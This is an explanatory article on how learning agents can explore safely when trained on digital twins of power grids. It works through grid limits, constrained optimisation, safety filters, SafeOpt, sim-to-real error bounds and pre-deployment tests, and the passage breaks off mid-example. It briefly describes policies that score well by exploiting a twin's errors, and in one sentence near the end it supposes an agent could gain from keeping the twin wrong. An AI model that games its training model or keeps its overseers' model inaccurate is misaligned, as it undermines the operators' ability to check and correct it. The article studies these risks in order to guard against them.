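# Safe exploration by learning agents inside digital twins of critical infrastructure

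## Digital twins, learning agents and safety limits

A digital twin is a model of a specific physical system, such as a power grid or a water network, that engineers update with measurements from that system and use to decide how to run it. A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and improves its choices based on the results. Training the agent on a digital twin lets it try actions, including bad ones, without harming anyone. However, if the twin is inaccurate, behavior that was safe in training may be unsafe on the real system. Once the agent starts to run the real system, its actions also change the measurements that engineers use to correct the twin.

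### A model tied to one physical system

*The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) defines a digital twin as a model that mimics the structure and behaviour of a system, takes in data from that system as it changes, makes predictions and informs decisions. The definition is adapted from a 2020 aerospace one, with a sentence added to stress that information has to flow both ways. The model receives measurements from the physical system and informs decisions that change that system, carried out by a program or by a person in a control room. The name came into use at NASA around 2010, for simulations meant to mirror the life of an individual vehicle.

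An ordinary simulator lacks this two-way link. It may be very accurate and still represent no particular grid, or represent a grid only as it was when the data was entered. The distinction matters because researchers use the term "digital twin" loosely. *A Review of Digital Twin Technology* (Till, Black and Liu, 2023) found that some published twins of power systems have no physical counterpart and run on simulated measurements. Control rooms already use state estimators, which infer present voltages and flows from incomplete readings, and contingency analysis, which works out what would happen if a component failed. The review counts both tools as basic twins when they run on live data and operators act on the output.

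By the same test, Grid2Op is a simulator, because it computes realistic power flows on test grids but receives no data from a live grid. Researchers often use this open-source package from the French grid operator RTE to study learning agents in grids. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built their *RL2Grid* benchmark on it with several grid operators.

A twin can have errors in its state (the quantities it solves for, such as voltages and flows) or in its parameters (such as the electrical properties of a line). Calibration adjusts both until the twin's predictions match measurements.

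### Learning by trial

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scheme, reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives the state of the system, picks an action, and then receives a number, called the reward, and the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. In *RL2Grid*, a step lasts five minutes and an episode lasts a month. The reward combines points for keeping the grid running and for spare capacity on the lines with deductions for energy losses and for the cost of changing the output of power stations.

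Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. One common method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action currently estimated to be best and occasionally takes a random one. The method has no rule for separating random actions that waste a little energy from those that black out a city. Training can also take millions of steps, and on a real grid, one million five-minute steps would take nine and a half years.

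The risk of a blackout is a bigger problem than time. When a line on a transmission grid disconnects, its power moves at once to the remaining lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how serious a grid failure can be, although no learning agent was among its causes. According to the *28 April 2025 Blackout* page of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, an expert panel traced it to several interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, which led to fast rises in voltage and a cascade of disconnecting generators. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. An operator would have little chance to reverse a bad experiment by hand in that time. Nearly 60 million people lost power, and the last of them waited around 17 hours to get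 it back, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Yu and colleagues call it unacceptable to put conventional learning algorithms directly onto a real power system, and Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) reach the same judgement in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*. The cases they found of agents learning on real equipment come mainly from low-risk settings such as the energy management of buildings.

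AI safety researchers call this problem safe exploration, and it owes much of its standing in the field to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016). The paper uses an agent running a power grid as an example of a case where designers could hardly hard-code a defence against every possible failure. It recommends exploring in simulation as far as possible, but says that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary. The term predates the paper. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) credits it to Pecka and Svoboda (2014) and states the requirement that an agent respect safety constraints during its initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

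### What counts as unsafe on a grid

A safety limit is a bound that must not be crossed. For a power line the bound is thermal, since current heats the conductor. The usual measure is the loading ratio

ρ = |current| / rated current,

and the standing rule is ρ ≤ 1 on every line. A small excess does not destroy a line at once. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, set out how their Grid2Op benchmark handles this. Each line has a counter of consecutive steps with ρ above 1. The line disconnects when the counter passes an allowance, or immediately if ρ passes a higher threshold. Real operators have a comparable margin. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which governs the operation of transmission grids in the EU, they set current limits that include overloads admissible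 for a short time.

Some of a grid's limits apply at every instant, while others limit the total time spent outside a range. At connection points between 300 and 400 kilovolts in continental Europe, the regulation requires voltage to stay between 0.90 and 1.05 times the nominal value, or 360 to 420 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt base. The standard frequency range is within 0.05 hertz of the nominal 50 hertz. A lasting deviation may not exceed 0.2 hertz, and a momentary one may not exceed 0.8 hertz. The target is for frequency to spend at most 15,000 minutes a year, a little over ten days, outside the standard range.

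The remaining rule, the N-1 criterion, requires the grid to be able to lose any single component and stay within its limits. In European practice, "any single component" means any event on a list that the operator maintains and must simulate at least every 15 minutes. The grid is in an alert state if it is within all its limits but one listed event would push it beyond them whatever the operator did. The regulation suspends the criterion during switching sequences and for as long as operators need to prepare and carry out a corrective action. This exemption matters for an agent whose actions consist of switching. Operators have to compute compliance with N-1 on a model because they can't measure it, so the reliability of the result depends on the model's accuracy.

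### Reward under a limit on cost

The most common way to give an agent both a goal and a set of limits is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. In one line:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, sₜ is the state of the grid at step t, and aₜ is the action the policy selects in that state. R is the reward. C is the cost, which is positive when a limit is broken and zero otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Σ is the sum over the steps, and E is the average over all possible sequences of events under the policy, weighted by their probability. The limit on the average total cost is d. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A problem with several kinds of limit has a separate C and d for each.

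The definition of C matters a good deal. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) defines C using the share of lines above their limit and the share of connection points outside the voltage band. On a test grid of 186 lines, a single overloaded line therefore adds about 0.005 to C, whether it is 1 per cent or 50 per cent over its limit.

A limit on average cost also doesn't distinguish frequent small violations from rare severe ones. If each step with an overload costs 1 and there is no discounting, a limit of d = 0.01 allows one run in a hundred to contain one bad step. It also allows one run in ten thousand to contain a hundred bad steps in a row, which could mean a blackout on a real grid. Su and colleagues point out that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant, and that averaged limits are popular partly because they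 are easier to fit into existing algorithms. Researchers can also require that the total cost stay under d with a set probability, or set d to zero. If costs are never negative, an average of zero rules out every violation that has a positive probability. But the E in the formula averages only over what the model treats as possible, so a policy that satisfies the CMDP on a digital twin may still violate its limits on the real grid.

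### One overloaded line, from measurement to measurement

This example uses invented figures for a grid of four substations, A, B, C and D. A power station at A supplies a town at D, which draws 700 megawatts. Lines connect A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and C to D. The table gives each line's current limit as the corresponding power.

| Line | Limit (MW) | Flow before (MW) | ρ before | Flow with B–C open (MW) | ρ after |
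|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 350 | 0.70 |
| A–C | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 350 | 0.88 |
| B–D | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 350 | 0.88 |
| C–D | 380 | 400 | 1.05 | 350 | 0.92 |
| B–C | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | – |

Line C–D is overloaded. The loop begins when the control room receives noisy, incomplete measurements of flows, voltages, demand and switch positions.

The next step is to update the twin. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (Hu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), the model first forecasts the new state, and a filter then shifts the forecast towards the new measurements, according to how uncertain the forecast and measurements are. The controller chooses an action only after this correction. The order matters because an error in estimated demand changes how much power the controller draws from generators and storage,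 which in turn changes the flows on lines elsewhere.

An agent exploring on the twin can ask power stations to change their output, which costs money, or it can reconfigure the grid by switching circuit breakers. Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, stress that switching is cheap because the breakers are already in place and often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Marchesini and colleagues are more cautious, noting that experts still debate how often each component can switch without wear. The difficulty is the number of options. They count 55 possible rearrangements for a substation where seven elements meet, and one substation on a larger test grid can allow more than 65,000. The agent may try any of them on the twin, including those that black out the simulated grid.

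One of its trials is to open line B–C. Taking a line away to relieve another seems odd, but line B–C has been carrying power from B to C, and all of that power then has to leave through C–D. Engineers estimate the effect with a simple formula:

flow on line ℓ after opening line e = f(ℓ) + L(ℓ, e) × f(e)

where f(ℓ) and f(e) are the present flows and L, the line-outage distribution factor, is the share of e's flow that shifts onto ℓ. For C–D and B–C in this grid L is −0.5, so the flow on C–D falls from 400 to 400 − 0.5 × 100 = 350 megawatts, and ρ from 1.05 to 0.92. The formula leaves out losses and voltage changes. Krame Kadurha and colleagues, whose controller searches among actions without a learned rule, use it only to draw up a shortlist, and then simulate each candidate with the full equations for ten minutes ahead.

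Before the agent may act on the real grid, engineers test whether the policy it learned on the twin (the candidate policy) can replace the one now running there (the baseline policy), which they accept as safe. They freeze the candidate, run it on situations it has not trained on, and compare its violations with those of the baseline. They may also pass its actions through a safety filter, a separate check that blocks or changes an action predicted to break a limit.

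In the example, opening B–C cures the overload but leaves the grid short of N-1, because the loss of line A–B would then send all 700 megawatts through C–D, which can carry 380. Opening B–C is defensible for the minutes that power stations near D need to take over 320 megawatts of the town's demand. After that, the loss of any one line leaves the others within their limits. A candidate policy that learned to open B–C and do nothing more should fail the check, even though every ρ in the last column is below 1.

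If the candidate passes, the breaker opens on the physical grid and the loop starts again with a new measurement, which should now show 350 megawatts on line C–D.

### Where danger enters

The reality gap is the difference between how the twin and the physical system respond to the same actions. Suppose demand at D has risen to 800 megawatts since the twin was last updated. Opening B–C then leaves 400 megawatts on line C–D instead of the 350 the twin predicted, and ρ is 1.05 instead of 0.92. The line is overloaded even though the agent did what it learned to do. Su and colleagues warn that inaccurate dynamics in a model can lead to unsafe actions, and that limits which hold in theory may fail in deployment for this reason.

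Training tends to make the gap worse than the twin's average error would suggest. An agent searches through many actions for those that score well, and an action can score well because the twin is wrong about it. The benchmark of Krame Kadurha and colleagues illustrates this clearly, though people rather than an agent found the trick. Its simulated attacker calls off an attack on a region whenever one of that region's attackable lines is already out of service. The team therefore wrote a policy that deliberately keeps selected lines disconnected, and they say that its effect depends on this rule. Storms don't follow this rule, so on a real grid the policy would give up capacity without getting that protection.

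The other danger is that the agent's actions affect the data later used to update the twin. While line B–C is open, it carries no current, so the operator learns nothing new about how it behaves under load. If the policy opens the line whenever demand is high, there will soon be no recent data on high demand with the line closed. The twin may then drift from the real grid in those conditions, with no measurement to show it, and the next candidate policy will train on that twin. An ordinary simulator doesn't have this problem because no data flows back into it. The National Academies warn that interactions between a twin, its physical counterpart and the people involved may even produce new instabilities. Tests of how an agent copes with a faulty model do not necessarily cover this danger. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, an error in the load estimate can lead the controller to act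 badly, but its actions do not affect the demand that the filter has to estimate.

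## What proofs guarantee about exploring within limits

Researchers have proved that certain methods keep an agent within limits while it explores. Some keep a measure of unsafe behavior below a set level on average. Others check each action before it takes effect, or let the agent try new settings only near ones that have already turned out safe. Every proof depends on assumptions about the system the agent acts on, so a guarantee proved for the twin does not cover the real grid without a further argument that the assumptions hold there too.

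### Limits on average cost

Lagrangian methods build the cost limit d of a CMDP into the reward by putting a price λ on cost, so that the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected total reward and the expected total cost of policy π. After each update the algorithm estimates the cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

The penalty weight rises while the constrained quantity is above its limit and falls once it is below, at a speed set by the constant η. Su and colleagues found that this approach is the most common in power-system research because it works with many kinds of limit. But the agent learns about the limit by breaking it. Early policies may break it by a wide margin, later ones may alternate between breaking and meeting it, and the method does not guarantee that the final policy complies. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in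 *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, add that learning gets harder as the agent improves, because rare violations give it little to learn from.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts how far the policy may move in one update. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose the new policy with the highest expected reward that meets the cost limit and stays within a distance κ of the old policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities of two policies differ. The cost of the new policy then satisfies

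J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2κ) × γA / (1 − γ)²

where A is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy all later ones. The bound leaves a lot of room. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.01, the cost may exceed the limit by 14, on a scale where the worst possible total is 100. The program that researchers run is also only an approximation of the update in the proof. As *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) describes it, CPO replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations around the current policy. Achiam and colleagues accordingly claim that their trained policies satisfy the constraints approximately.

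An agent can comply perfectly with an average limit and still cause the rare disasters mentioned earlier. If each overloaded step has a cost of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, an episode with an overload at every step has a total cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A limit of 10 therefore allows one such episode in ten, provided the other nine have no overloads.

Hao and colleagues replace expected cost with a measure of how soon the policy will violate a limit. In its simplest form, this is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps before the first violation. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.90 for a violation after 10 steps, 0.007 for one after 500 steps, and zero if the limits hold forever. The measure identifies states that are within every limit now but from which the policy will later break one. The team proved that each update raises reward and lowers this risk together, but the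 proof requires exact gradients and small enough steps, and an agent that learns from samples has to estimate its gradients. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, the trained policy came within about 1 per cent of the best possible result and stayed feasible in every state tested.

### Filters that check each action

The shield is the safety filter with the strongest formal basis. Engineers write the limits in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "never open this breaker twice within ten minutes". They also supply a simplified model of the system. An algorithm then works out in advance which actions, in each state of that model, keep it possible to obey the rules from then on. The shield blocks all others. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), this works with any learning algorithm, because the shield depends only on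 the rules, the simplified model and the actions it observes. The paper calls the need for such a model the method's main downside, but argues that it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state.

Where actions are quantities, such as megawatts, a filter can correct them instead of blocking them. The safety layer that Su and colleagues describe approximates the next value of a limited quantity as a linear function of the action, and then solves

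minimise |a − a_agent|²  subject to  h(s) + g(s) · a ≤ 0

Here a_agent is the action the agent proposed, h(s) is the amount by which the quantity would exceed its limit if a were zero, and g(s) is the effect of each unit of action. The result is the smallest correction that keeps the predicted quantity within its limit.

In the four-substation grid used earlier, line C–D carries 400 megawatts against a limit of 380 when the town at D draws 700. The line carries four-sevenths of whatever the town takes from the power station at A. Suppose the agent requests 20 megawatts from generators near D. That would reduce the flow on C–D only to 389, so the filter raises the request to 35, which brings the flow down to 380. Now suppose, as before, that demand has risen to 800 megawatts but the twin still records 700. The filter makes the same correction, and the line carries 437 megawatts, 15 per cent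 over its limit. To be safe against an error of 100 megawatts in demand, the filter would have to request 135 megawatts instead of 35. Engineers can build in such a margin only if they know how large the error can be, and the margin constrains the agent at every step, including those at which the twin is right.

A check that looks one step ahead can also let the system into a state from which no action avoids a violation. Control barrier functions prevent this. Engineers find a function B that is positive or zero only in states within the limits, and the filter accepts an action only if

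B(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × B(present state), with κ between 0 and 1

If B starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, and the system never leaves the set. The proof requires an acceptable action in every state where B is not negative, and finding a function with this property is the hard part. Predictive filters avoid this search by simulating actions. Before accepting an action, the filter simulates it, followed by a backup plan that brings the system to a condition known to be safe. If the simulated path stays within the limits, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter carries out the backup plan from the previous step, which is still available. According to the model, the system can therefore always reach a safe condition.

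These guarantees are therefore only as reliable as the model behind the filter. Su and colleagues warn that shields are hard to scale to complex or uncertain systems because they require detailed knowledge. Demonstrations often use small models. Tabas and Zhang, for example, use a simplified power system in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*. If the filter takes its predictions from the same twin the agent trained on, an error in the twin carries over to both the filter and the agent.

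### Safe sets that grow with each trial

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs no model of how the system evolves. It suits problems with a few adjustable settings, such as those of a controller, and it can learn from trials on the physical system. The algorithm describes the unknown safety margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x, tried or untried. The standard deviation is small near past trials and grows with distance from them. From the two figures the algorithm computes a cautious estimate of the margin:

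l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

In the version that *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) analyses, a setting x counts as safe if some setting z already in the safe set satisfies

l(z) − L × |x − z| ≥ 0

where L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the margin can change for each unit of change in the setting. Suppose a line has at least 40 megawatts of spare capacity at the present setting and L is 8 megawatts per notch. SafeOpt may then try settings up to five notches away. A trial five notches out narrows the uncertainty there, and if the margin turns out comfortable, the safe set grows again.

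Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might enlarge the set. It then tries the one whose result is most uncertain. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies this rule to a radio network, where enlarging the set can mean exploring regions with poorer coverage. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the controllers of small drones and shows the safe set growing over 13 trials.

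The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial breaks the limit. After a finite number of trials the set also covers, to a chosen accuracy, everything that safe steps from the starting point can reach. A better setting on the far side of an unsafe stretch stays out of reach. The multiplier β sets how cautious the estimate is. For a related algorithm, *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) uses

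βₜ = B + ν√(2(Iₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where B is an assumed bound on how irregular the margin can be as the setting varies, ν is the size of the measurement noise, and I is the most that the trials so far could have revealed.

*Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) points out that the algorithm needs at least one safe setting to start from. It also needs correct values of B and L, which the data can't confirm for settings the agent hasn't tried. If L in the example is really 16, the setting five notches away could put the line 40 megawatts over its limit. On a grid, flows jump when a line disconnects, and no finite L describes a jump. Su and colleagues found few applications to power systems and noted that the computation becomes heavy as the number of settings grows.

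### What an error in the twin can cost

An agent that trains on the twin meets its cost limit there. How much higher can the real cost be? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use it in this form:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + ε, where ε = c_max/(1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T/(1 − γ))

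c_max is the highest cost of a single step. The two errors, ε₀ and ε_T, are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between any event's probability on the twin and its probability on the physical system. ε₀ measures this distance for starting states, and ε_T measures it for next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits on the twin, with later steps weighted less.

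The derivation of the bound uses the worst possible total cost, M = c_max/(1 − γ). Changing the probabilities of the starting states by ε₀ changes the expected cost by at most Mε₀. A run that follows the twin for its first k steps and the physical system afterwards differs in only one transition from a run that follows the twin for k + 1 steps. Everything after that transition costs at most M, discounted by γ^(k+1), so the expected cost changes by at most γ^(k+1) × M × (the error in that transition). Adding up these changes for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on bounds the difference between a run entirely on the physical system and one entirely on the twin. The sum is at most Mγε_T/(1 − γ), and adding Mε₀ gives the formula.

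Let each overloaded step cost 1, with γ = 0.99, identical starting states and ε_T = 0.001. The twin then misplaces only a thousandth of the probability at each step. M is 100, and

ε = 100 × (0 + 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01) = 9.9

The real cost is guaranteed to stay within a limit of 10 only if the simulated cost stays under 0.1. The small error uses up almost the whole allowance because it can recur at every step and because a single wrong transition may lead to lasting trouble. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so the guarantee weakens over longer horizons. For γ = 0.999, the bound is 999 out of a possible 1,000, which guarantees practically nothing.

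Part of this looseness comes from the usual proof, which can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed the double counting, and for an error of at most 0.001 in every state their formula gives 9.0 instead of 9.9. They also constructed a pair of systems that reaches this bound, which proves that no better one is possible from the size of the error alone. In terms of cost, an example is a twin that never has an overload and a physical system that has a one in a thousand chance at each step of entering an overload that never ends, so the simulated cost is zero and the real cost is 9.0. For γ = 0.999 the improved bound is about 500 out of a possible 1,000, which is still too weak to be useful.

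A grid presents two further obstacles. First, total variation ignores how far apart two predictions are. If the twin predicts a flow of exactly 350 megawatts and the real flow is exactly 351, the distance is 1, the highest possible value, although the error is harmless. Second, ε_T depends on the states that the candidate policy visits, and engineers can estimate it only from measurements of the physical system in those states, where the baseline policy may seldom go. The twin's good record under present practice therefore becomes weaker evidence of its accuracy as the candidate departs further from that practice. The survey gives a version of the lemma for this situation, with one term for the model's error on the data it was fitted to and another for the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data.

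### Training on many twins at once

Domain randomisation is the usual way to handle an uncertain model. Engineers create many versions of the simulator, with parameters such as friction or motor strength drawn at random from a plausible range, and train one policy on all of them. The policy has to meet the cost limit on average over the versions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a policy can still be unsafe on the real system, even if every version is nearly correct.

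In the counterexample, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. Each leads either to a busy state, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to an idle state with neither. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the busy state's total discounted cost is 99. In every simulated version, the first action leads to the busy state with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.50. On the real system, both probabilities are 0.01 higher. The first action's expected cost in simulation is 99 × 0.51 = 50.49, which exactly meets the cost limit, and the agent takes it because it brings more reward. Its real expected cost is 99 × 0.52 = 51.48, which exceeds the limit, while the second action would have been safe. Averaging over the simulated versions cannot help here because they all underestimate the probability of reaching the busy state. Widening the range of parameters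 may not help either. In a simulated race-car task, the policy still broke its limit in the test environment after the range of one throttle parameter was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

SPiDR adds a penalty wherever the simulated versions disagree. At each step it asks n versions to predict the next state, and it trains the agent on the cost

c(s, a) + k × v(s, a)

where v(s, a) is the variance of the n predictions, summed over the components of the state, and k is a constant. The agent thus pays for entering situations that the simulators predict poorly, even if none of them shows a violation there.

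The proof uses a variant of the gap bound that measures error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one prediction into the other, so an error of one megawatt counts as one megawatt. If W is the largest such distance between any version and the real system, the extra real cost is at most the average of γL_C W/(1 − γ) over the states and actions visited, where L_C is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. If the penalty is at least as large as this term in every state, the penalised cost in simulation is at least as high as the real cost, so a policy that meets the limit with the penalty also meets it on the real system.

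The theorem assumes that the penalty is large enough. A second result by As and colleagues supports this assumption. It shows that disagreement among the versions bounds the real error with high probability if the real system is statistically close to the mixture of simulated versions and the versions' predictions have some minimum spread. More simulations do not reduce the part of the bound that depends on how close the real system is to the mixture. Suppose every version of a grid model lacks the same protection relay. The versions may then make the same wrong prediction about a disturbance, and the penalty would be zero. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming a minimum spread, but engineers who work only with the models cannot tell whether they are in one.

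The team trained policies in simulation for a small race car and a four-legged robot, then ran them on the real machines, with five trials per policy for the car and ten for the robot. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within the limits on both. However, the team chose k partly on the machines, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost came close to the limit. A large enough starting value makes even the first run safe, but nobody can tell from simulation alone how large that is. For a grid operator, tuning k this way would mean a series of trial deployments.

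### Testing a candidate before it acts

Dejavu, a method Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, makes no assumption about the quality of the simulator. It tests each finished candidate policy on data that the baseline policy has already collected from the physical system in normal operation, and the candidate doesn't act until it passes. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) also used real data to choose among policies trained in simulation, but their method, a relative of SafeOpt, has to try the policies out on the real machine.

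The method begins by reweighting the baseline's data. Engineers train a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline, and freeze it. For every action in the baseline's records they compute the weight

w = (probability that the candidate would take this action) / (probability that the baseline would take it)

Multiplying the cost of each step by all the weights up to that step, and averaging over episodes, gives the candidate's expected cost on the real system:

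J_C(candidate) = E_baseline[ Σ γᵗ × w₀w₁…wₜ × cₜ ]

This reweighting needs no model of the grid. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the grid's responses. The response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. If the baseline opens line B–C in 10 per cent of overloads and the candidate would do so in 20 per cent, an overload in which the baseline opened the line counts twice, and one in which the line stayed closed counts 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 times. The baseline must therefore sometimes take every action the candidate might take, because a controller that always responds to the same state in the same way produces no data about the alternatives.

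The product of many weights can become very large, so Dejavu caps it, at about 2.7 in the published tests. The proof assumes that the product never reaches the cap. To keep the product low, training penalises the candidate for moving far from the baseline.

The next step is a statistical test in the form of a betting game. The tester starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the proposition that the candidate's expected cost is at the limit or above. After each episode the capital changes:

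capital ← capital × (1 + b × (m − Y))

Y is the weighted cost of the episode and m is the cost limit, both divided by the highest possible weighted cost. The tester must fix the stake b before seeing the episode. Clean episodes increase the capital and costly ones reduce it. If the candidate is unsafe, the capital does not grow on average, and by Jean Ville's 1939 theorem the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 1/α, or 20 for an error level of 0.05. With an ordinary test, checking the result after every episode and stopping at the first success would raise the error rate. Here the bound holds for any number of checks, so the operator can stop as soon as the candidate passes.

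An operator who keeps improving a policy will run many tests, and a 5 per cent risk of error in each one adds up. Dejavu fixes a total error budget α for the lifetime of the system and releases it in shrinking portions: α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, summing to α. When a candidate passes, later tests can reuse its portion, because passing a safe candidate is not an error and uses none of the budget. When a candidate fails, the next one can be tested on the same data, provided the error levels were set before the data came in. In the published tests α was 0.075, with another 0.025 for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. By the theorem, the probability that even one deployed policy breaks the cost limit is then at most 10 per cent, however many updates there are.

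Tangri and Calliess ran their tests entirely in software, using a second simulator in place of the real system. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic and ran each of three benchmarks with 20 random seeds.

| Benchmark | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | How the "real" system differs | Average "real" steps used by Dejavu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a running robot | speed above 3.21 m/s | 5 | motor response 10–30% stronger | 9.57 million |
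| PointGoal, navigation among hazards | entering a hazard region | 8 | motor response 10–30% stronger, commands delayed by one step | 8.65 million |
| IcyLake, crossing a 4 × 4 grid | stepping on an icy tile | 1.4 | moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. CPO, which learned directly on the "real" system, earned the most reward but frequently deployed policies that broke the limit. HCPI, a 2015 method that also tests candidates on the baseline's data, was safe but hardly improved on its initial policy. SPiDR was also safe and used no "real" data in training, although the researchers had tuned its penalty separately for each benchmark with trial runs on the "real" system.

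The proof requires the weights to stay below the cap, but some exceeded it in the experiments. On average, 98 per cent of the total weight remained after capping on IcyLake, 92 per cent on PointGoal and 80 per cent on HalfCheetahVelocity. Any loss makes the estimate of a candidate's cost too low. If the 20 per cent loss on HalfCheetahVelocity were spread evenly over an episode, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, against a cost limit of 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, since weights build up over time and later steps count for less. Still, the proof does not guarantee the good result on HalfCheetahVelocity, which rests on experimental evidence.

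### What the test costs, and what it assumes

The price of ignoring the simulator's quality is data. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of episodes before a candidate passes is at least

2 × ln(1/α) × (headroom / slack)

and more if the weighted costs vary a lot between episodes. The slack is the distance between the candidate's expected cost and the limit. The headroom is the distance between the limit and the highest possible weighted cost. At an error level of 0.05 and a ratio of 50, this is 2 × 3.0 × 50, or about 300 episodes. With the figures used above (a limit of 10 on a scale of 100, and weights capped at 2.7), the headroom is about 262, so a ratio of 50 corresponds to a candidate with an expected cost of 4.8, less than half the limit. Even a candidate that never causes an overload needs about 160 clean episodes to pass.

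The test has to count every step after an episode ends at the maximum cost. On a grid with five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, ending each episode after a day would add 5.5 to the estimated cost, more than half the allowance. Two-day episodes would add only 0.3, but testing one candidate once would take 300 of them, or about 20 months. At that pace, the 9.57 million steps that Dejavu used on HalfCheetahVelocity would take 91 years.

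A more accurate twin shortens the wait for a candidate to pass the test because a smaller gap ε guarantees more slack. The slack is at least the real limit minus the simulated cost minus ε, apart from the small allowance for the end of the episode. In the earlier example, a simulated cost of 0.1 and a gap of 9.9 use up the whole limit of 10, so the bound guarantees no slack and the candidate might never pass. A poor twin can make the test reject one candidate after another, but it cannot make the test approve an unsafe policy more often than the error level allows.

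The proof requires that nobody train or select the candidate with the data that will test it, because a candidate fitted to those episodes would look better on them than it is. Digital twins make this condition harder to meet, since engineers also calibrate the twin with measurements taken under the baseline policy. If they calibrate the twin on the test episodes and then train the candidate on it, the test is no longer valid. They would have to reserve some episodes for testing alone, which makes the wait even longer.

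Dejavu also limits expected cost, so a candidate that passes may still cause a rare disaster. Its proof assumes that episodes are independent, that each starts from the same distribution of states, and that the system's behaviour does not change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems in continuous operation have no resets and do change over time. A grid starts each day as the previous day left it, and data from a mild summer is little help in predicting overloads in January. During a 20-month test, operators may add lines and power stations, and customers may change when they use electricity, sometimes in response to the agent's actions.

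## What theory says when the agent changes the data it learns from

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that the physical system stays the same whichever policy runs it. Once an agent controls the real system, it may no longer be possible to identify the system's parameters from the data. The agent's search may favor policies that score well only because of the twin's errors, people and markets may adapt to the policy, and the agent may even gain from keeping the twin wrong.

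### Feedback can hide the system's parameters

Take an invented system with one state and one control:

x′ = 1.0x + 0.5u + w

Here x is the deviation of a voltage from its target, u is the correction that a regulator applies, x′ is the deviation one step later, and w is a random disturbance. The baseline policy is u = −0.8x. Substituting it gives

x′ = (1.0 − 0.5 × 0.8)x + w = 0.6x + w

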